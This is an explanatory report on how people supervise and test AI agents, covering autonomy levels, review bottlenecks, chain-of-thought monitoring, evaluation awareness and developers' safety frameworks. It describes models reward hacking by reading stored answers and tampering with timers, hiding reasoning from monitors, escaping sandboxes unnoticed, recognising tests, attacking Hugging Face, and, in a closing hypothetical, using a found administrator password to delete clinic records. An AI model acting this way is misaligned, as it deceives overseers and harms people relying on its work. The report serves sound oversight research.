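Supervising an agent takes time and an understanding of the work. Long autonomous runs give people more to check and less chance to learn how the agent reached its results. Developers increasingly use other AI models to read agents' actions and reasoning, which helps, but during 2026 the best models became able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

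### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How they share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
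| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent needs the user only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions while the user watches |

The user at level 4 is called an approver but doesn't approve every step. An agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the level of autonomy as a design choice. The same model could help a user search for economic reports at level 1, or plan and write the whole study at level 3 while the user comments on drafts. But every request for approval takes the user's time, so people have a reason to choose a higher level.

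### More work than people can review

Suppose agents make 100 changes to a company's software and 5 of them are harmful. Reviewers have time to read a fifth of the changes, picked at random, and they catch 80% of the harmful ones they read. The number that gets through is

harmful changes × (1 − share reviewed × share caught) = 5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.2

Changing one number at a time shows which matter most:

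| What changes | Harmful changes made | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4.2 |
| Reviewers catch every harmful change they read | 5 | 4.0 |
| Reviewers catch only 40% | 5 | 4.6 |
| Reviewers read half of the changes | 5 | 3.0 |
| Reviewers read all of the changes | 5 | 1.0 |
| Agents make half as many harmful changes | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Agents make 200 changes and reviewers still read 20 | 10 | 9.2 |

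Reading more carefully helps little when most changes go unread. Doubling the agents' output more than doubles the number of harmful changes missed, because the same 20 reviews cover only a tenth of the work. If the agents also became twice as reliable, 5 of the 200 changes would be harmful and 4.6 would get through, which is slightly worse than at the start. Choosing better which changes to read helps more. If reviewers could pick 20 of the original 100 changes that included 4 of the 5 harmful ones, only 1.8 would get through.

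These numbers are invented, but review does seem to be falling behind. Chen and Stratton found that review became the bottleneck in firms that used coding agents. Meanwhile, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

### Late checks, routine approvals and lost context

Checking late also means that more work may have to be redone after each mistake. An agent that misreads a date format in its first few minutes may spend the day writing code that depends on the error and tests that repeat it. If a mistake is equally likely at any moment, a person who checks every 10 minutes will find an average of 5 minutes of work built on it, while a person who checks after eight hours will find an average of four hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that such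 a cascade can be slow and difficult to untangle. The finished work may also hide the cause, as when GPT-6 Astra presented the failed runs of its own experiment to Epoch AI as a finding.

Claude Code normally avoids this delay by asking for approval before each step, but this can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different. Users can instead run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do but needs adjusting for each new capability. They can also turn the requests off, but Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations and offers auto mode as a safer way to skip them.

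A reviewer also needs to know the work well enough to judge it. Programmers learn why each part of the code is there by writing it, and may not learn this if they only approve the results. Feng and colleagues see this as a reason to choose level 2 for some work, even when the agent could do the task, so that people keep practising their skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance as a risk even at level 1 of a similar scale. The concern is plausible, but neither paper measured how quickly reviewers lose their skills.

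### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Turn length increased smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users' trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, and that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Turn length measures running time, so it can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons.

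Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupted with context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. The data also can't show how many mistakes they missed.

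On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped on its own to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they depend on the model recognising that it is unsure. Claude Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real, so it probably would not have asked when a person most needed to know.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. About 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications, and Claude could not see any review that customers did later.

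### Reward hacking

A supervisor who can't read all of an agent's code may rely on tests, but agents sometimes pass tests by cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for calculating running totals, such as turning 3, 1 and 4 into 3, 4 and 8. The scoring program timed o3's program and compared its output with a correct answer calculated in advance. o3's program found and returned that stored answer instead of calculating the totals, and it interfered with the timing, so it seemed perfectly accurate and almost infinitely fast.

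Misunderstanding does not explain all such cases. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though people earned money for high scores.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its main set of tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the main set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program. The true rates may be higher, since each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

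Cheating makes a passed test least reliable as evidence on hard tasks. Suppose a model passes by cheating in 10% of the attempts that it can't solve honestly. If it honestly solves 60 out of 100 attempts at an easy task, another 4 pass by cheating, so 6% of the passes are false. If it honestly solves only 5 out of 100 attempts at a hard task, another 9.5 pass by cheating, so 66% of the passes are false. Hard tasks are also where a person would find it hardest to judge the code.

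METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating during training also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. It cites experiments, including OpenAI's, in which strong pressure of this kind led models to evade the monitor instead of becoming honest. METR thinks it may be safer to use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring program and then fix them. In 2025 the cheating was easy to recognise, because the models openly described it and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. If such blatant cases disappeared, METR would want to check more carefully that the problem had gone away.

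### When nobody in a team checks

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that dividing a job among several agents often weakens safeguards, even though the agents can check one another's work. They had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000.

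No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not contact one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the finished programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

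The ranking was different on a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who tested only a single agent, or a team on only one task, could therefore badly misjudge how a team would behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had done these three things, the difference shrank to about 4 points. This is good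 evidence for their explanation, though not proof, because another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour. The link was also much weaker in the news task.

Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one coding agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part. A human supervisor could use the same arrangement. It is less clear that agents should generally take more initiative, because although the sepsis agents did too little outside their assigned tasks, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did far too much.

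### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought sometimes reveals why it did something when its actions and results may not. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should use this opportunity to monitor agents and try to preserve it. The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposes an automated monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that a system can block the action or a person can look more closely.

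Korbak and colleagues start their argument from the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces. If a problem needs a longer series of steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory on hard enough tasks. Models also tend to write out some reasoning when they don't need to, but the researchers consider this habit less dependable.

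Early results from monitoring models' reasoning were encouraging. OpenAI ran a METR monitor on o3's reasoning in 2,752 past requests. METR read the 15 most suspicious cases and confirmed that the model had been reasoning about reward hacking. OpenAI later found that monitors given only actions and final outputs did far worse than those given the chain of thought, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

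But a chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer. Researchers can test this by giving a model a clue and checking whether its reasoning reveals that it used the clue. METR (2025) found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to tell that it had done so. This supports the working-memory argument, but it is less reassuring about simple actions, such as deleting a database, that an agent can take with very little reasoning.

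Korbak and colleagues also warned that the opportunity might not last. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, and rewarding reasoning for looking good may make it less truthful. New architectures might let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

By late 2026 some of this had happened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without writing any steps GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. When a model works this way,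 a monitor has no written reasoning to read.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki also worked on, found that models could do more without written reasoning when their base models were better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. If so, the problem is partly a side effect of making models better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that all frontier developers should publish how text prediction relates to ability without written reasoning in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

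Models are also gaining control over what they write. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described their lack of control as reassuring. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to. OpenAI's November research found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control.

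AISI also tested a monitor that saw only an agent's actions, which is roughly all supervisors would have if written reasoning stopped being informative. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The test does not measure how often unnoticed escapes would happen in ordinary use, but it suggests that watching actions alone would be a poor substitute for also reading the model's reasoning.

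The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models can be trained to be easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had become less informative. Researchers do not yet know whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, think fully autonomous agents should not be built. They define these as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around such limits, and actions that are each harmless could combine to do damage. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms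 and no clear benefit from giving up all human control, and they prefer agents that people still partly control.

In 1980, US warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people in charge, but it also shows that they need independent evidence and enough time to examine it to be useful. Someone reviewing a day of an agent's work may have neither.

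The definition is hard to apply because coding agents already write and run their own code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how well their limits work. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but they broke out of it. A developer who means to build a partly autonomous agent could therefore produce one that is fully autonomous under this definition.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some people support full autonomy, for instance because it might compensate for human errors. A more practical argument is that people can supervise well without approving everything. Anthropic argues that people only need to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and AI reviewers could help put them in that position.

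In the earlier example with 100 changes, suppose an AI reviewer reads them all and flags 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. A person then has about 8 changes to read, 3 of them harmful. If the person catches 80% of those 3, 2.6 harmful changes get through, down from 4.2, and the person reads less than half as much. The AI reviewer can also read more as the agents produce more.

The benefit of AI review depends on whether the reviewer detects what the agent missed. The two agents that ran Anthropic's shop used the same model and shared many blind spots, and mutual review did not reliably help the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. However, an AI-based system at Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, so AI reviewers can catch serious problems. To keep pace, they must improve at least as fast as the agents they check. AISI still considers monitoring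 useful, but it saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse on its own.

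## Can tests before release still show what a model can and will do?

Developers test each model before release to try to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave, which helps people supervise it more sensibly. In 2025, developers could still use the results to argue that the best models were too weak to cause certain kinds of catastrophe. By late 2026, models were too capable for many of the tests and often recognised them, so developers were turning to other evidence, including data from inside their own companies.

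### From test result to decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan that ties safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. If tests show that a new model is clearly below a threshold, the existing safeguards are enough.

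Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so developers test easier abilities that such help would require, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A model that fails these tests is presumably below the threshold, but a pass is inconclusive because making a weapon takes many other skills. If a model passes, the developer must either find a harder test or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

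In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. These include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI also applied its "High" safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the High threshold of meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm.

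By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as if any new model could pose a "high" risk, and was strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity work. On 7 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined that its Astra model might have reached the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity, and it began to monitor all of the model's work with tools.

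Assuming the worst is sensible when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they could prevent. A filter on questions about pathogens inconveniences some biologists. But a developer that can't rule out that a model would dangerously speed up AI research might have to stop using the model for research, which would be a very heavy burden. And once a developer assumes that every new model has crossed a threshold, the threshold no longer helps it decide which models need more care.

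### Thresholds for automating AI research

A model that does AI research could help to build a better model, which could then help to build the next. If this made progress much faster, people would have less time to test each model and fix its faults. All three companies had thresholds for this danger in 2025:

| Developer | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI progress accelerates dramatically, with about two years of average past progress in one year |
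| OpenAI | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model can improve itself, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | The model makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

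Some of these thresholds describe a job the model could do, and others describe a rate of progress. A model could meet one kind without meeting the other. For example, a company might double its pace of progress using agents that write code quickly but couldn't replace even a junior researcher, because they still need an expert to choose the experiments.

The companies differed more on general autonomy. Anthropic's checkpoint called for a closer look at any model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research topic and attached no fixed safeguards to it. Google DeepMind defined levels of what it called instrumental reasoning at which a model might understand its situation and evade basic monitoring well enough to undermine human control.

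Someone has to infer from test scores whether a model has reached any of these thresholds, because none of them is itself a test score. That inference can be wrong even when the scores are right.

### How METR argued that GPT-5 posed little risk

In its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, METR concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to be catastrophic. The dangers it considered were AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires money and computers, keeps itself running and evades attempts to shut it down. METR repeated the argument in November for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and set out each step.

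METR measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fitted the existing trend. To make a pessimistic projection for April 2026, METR resampled its data many times, calculated a growth rate from each sample, and took a projection higher than 97.5% of the others. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured one. METR thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours.

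The last step of the argument was that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. An agent at that level would fail about half the time at tasks such as rebuilding an old video game just by playing it. Rogue replication would require much more reliable work in the real world, with police or fraud investigators trying to stop the agent.

How much AI agents can speed up research depends on how long people take to check their code. METR estimated that reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, a programmer would be ten times as fast if checking took 10% of that time, and five times as fast if it took 20%. To speed up more than tenfold, people would have to accept most of the code with little review, and agents would have to be far more reliable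 before that was worthwhile.

METR also assumed that its tasks made agents look better than they are. In its trial that year, AI had slowed experienced programmers down. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

This was a good argument at the time, mainly because the margin was wide enough that the measurements did not have to be exact. METR recalculated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon in two ways. Counting successful cheating as success gave 3 hours 50 minutes, and excluding seven faulty tasks gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Both results were far below 20 hours.

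But the conclusion depended on the trend continuing, and METR said it could not rule out a sudden jump. It also depended on information from OpenAI. A model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this. That check is only useful if training has not taught the model to hide its reasoning, so METR had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist" covering such matters. In November, METR said it had not verified the company's answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the November report.

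### How the margin disappeared

The margin lasted about three months. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, already close to the pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models in April. This central estimate was still below the 20 hours that METR had judged too low for a catastrophe, but the confidence interval reached 66 hours, and METR's case had rested on the upper end of what was plausible.

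The November report contained an early sign of the problem. To see how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR could therefore show that a model was far below 20 hours, but it would have had trouble showing that a stronger model was just below 20 hours. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, but models will presumably become too capable for those to measure as well.

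Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. A forum post by wunan quotes a critic who noted that, according to one of the company's system cards (technical reports published with new models), all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Heavy users of the model estimated that it sped up their own work by a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3. The discussion includes the objection that programmers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

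Anthropic nevertheless relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

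METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Since Opus 4.6's release, METR's tests had indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but some of it depended on months of public use, so a developer deciding whether to release a new model wouldn't have that kind of evidence.

### Models that recognise tests

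Besides measuring what a model can do, developers test what it tends to do, such as whether it admits a mistake it could hide. These tests are much less useful if the model knows it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported trying to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The training cut the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models wrote more often in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the chain of thought to change this belief, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising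 the tests.

The same month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that it was far more aware of its situation than earlier models. According to the system card, the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of automated behaviour tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the network activity that represents the idea of a fake situation, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though Anthropic still considered the model a real improvement on its predecessors.

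Newer models often write that they suspect a test. Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's answers when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. The November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more such signs than in the earlier model. The 13% and 41.1% figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the ability has grown.

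The harm to a test depends on how many of its scenarios the model recognises. In the worst case, a model always behaves well once it recognises a test and never mistakes a real situation for one. If it recognises a share s of the scenarios, then

measured rate of misconduct = (1 − s) × real rate

If s is 13%, the real rate is 1.15 times the measured rate. The multiple rises to 1.7 at 41.1%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. If models mention every test they recognise, the results from 2025 and 2026 are somewhat too favourable but still useful. But models may well recognise more tests than they mention, especially now that they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Scenarios about severe misconduct are probably also the easiest to recognise, because researchers have to contrive them.

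But a model may write that it suspects a situation is fake and then act no differently. The suspicion can even make its behaviour worse, as in Anthropic's simulated break-ins, where the models that did serious harm had all written that at least part of the situation was fake. Such tests might therefore exaggerate what a model would do to a target it knew was real. That is only partly reassuring, because in the actual break-ins the models explained away signs that their targets were real.

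Evaluation awareness also seems to matter less for tests of ability, because a model that knows it is being tested may still try hard. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, and the model's scores were in line with other benchmarks, but METR acknowledged that this evidence was weak.

Laboratory tests would have limits even if models never recognised that they were being tested. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a model that shows no failures in tests may still be unreliable in other settings. This is partly because serious failures can be rare. If a model has no failures in n independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Anthropic's first review of its security tests found harmful conduct in about one run in 23,500. Ruling out a rate that high with the same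 confidence would take about 70,000 runs without a failure, in situations similar enough to those in which the model would later work.

### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator who can't tell from test scores whether AI is speeding up research can look at the research itself. In early 2026 METR tried out closer access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for a pilot study of the risk that agents inside these companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR reported on the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined that company in more depth.

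METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The access was generous but incomplete. Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

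METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but some of the evidence behind that guess is secret.

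Internal data clearly helped in judging the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up, but this argument fails once unreleased models are included. Being inside the company also helped METR judge how seriously to take dramatic claims. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Taken literally, this would exceed the tenfold speed-up that METR had treated as a danger in 2025. But METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and models were improving only about twice as fast. Researchers who write code quickly still have to wait for training runs, and many of their extra experiments lead nowhere.

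Anthropic's second threshold in 2025 was two years of progress in one year, or a doubling of the pace. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa notes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

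METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed by the November assessment. The uncertainty is so large that nobody can tell from the index alone whether Anthropic was above or below two. A threshold defined this way is hard to use as a trigger for safeguards, because a developer can always find a defensible estimate that puts it on the side it prefers.

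The redactions make the assessment hard to check. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on secret evidence, and it listed the important items it could and could not discuss, but it could not publish the items themselves. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded this drawback but defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors.

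That reason is credible, and the redactions may be good for safety if they slow a race. But METR's team was not unanimous, and outsiders can't check who was right by repeating the analysis, as they could with a public benchmark. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the model that most of them ran on. Safeguards that apply only at release could not have prevented the attack. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI had applied its risk assessments to models that outsiders could use, but to internal models only in some cases, where the danger was that a model might get around oversight.

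On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the attack and the evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. OpenAI also tightened its monitoring rules, and now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a warning of a serious security breach is false. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work.

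Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This was not very convincing, because Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier.

A second pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During this pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, called the decision one of the clearest recent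 examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour.

The shelved release shows that tests can still reveal that a model is unfit. Evaluation awareness casts much more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If a model deceives its testers even though it may have recognised the test, they have a strong reason not to release it.

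A good test result needs support from other evidence, and OpenAI wants to collect this evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to make them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

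METR's argument about GPT-5 was in effect a simple safety case. Its main claim was that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue that the model would not try to do harm, or that it could not get out if it tried. Evaluation awareness undermines the evidence that a model would not try. Whether it could get out is easier to test, because a developer can attack its own defences.

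Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI moved the work to an environment without internet access and had its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI could then fix these weaknesses, but it can't know how many its models missed, and a later model may be better at finding them.

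OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* shows that by November the precautions covered three stages: research, internal use and release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage, so the company now has to approve a model before its own staff start using it. This matters because a model used inside the company can access valuable systems and help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

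*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that during research, OpenAI's system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This would have limited the damage at Hugging Face only if OpenAI's staff had acted on the early signs they saw.

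## Who is accountable for what an AI agent does?

As of December 2026, the company that uses an AI agent is usually the first to be held responsible for harm the agent causes, mainly because it has a contract with whoever suffers the loss. The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold legally liable. A hypothetical case set in the EU illustrates the difficulties.

### One deletion, four parties

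A small software company runs the appointment system for a chain of dental clinics and has built a coding agent on a large AI developer's model. One evening a programmer at the company tells the agent to remove duplicate patient records, then goes home. At 2 a.m. the agent runs out of disk space. It finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to delete files that it takes for old copies but that are the clinics' live records and only backup. The clinics lose €200,000.

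| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | In tests, the model sometimes used passwords it found | The model's training and default safeguards | Train the model to ask before deleting data |
| Deployer (the software company) | The developer's general warning, and where the password was | The agent's permissions and the backups | Give the agent a restricted account and keep a backup elsewhere |
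| User (the programmer) | The agent had done similar jobs without trouble | The instruction and the time of the run | Try the job on a copy first |
| Client (the clinics) | The company used "AI tools" | The choice of supplier | Insist on a separate backup |

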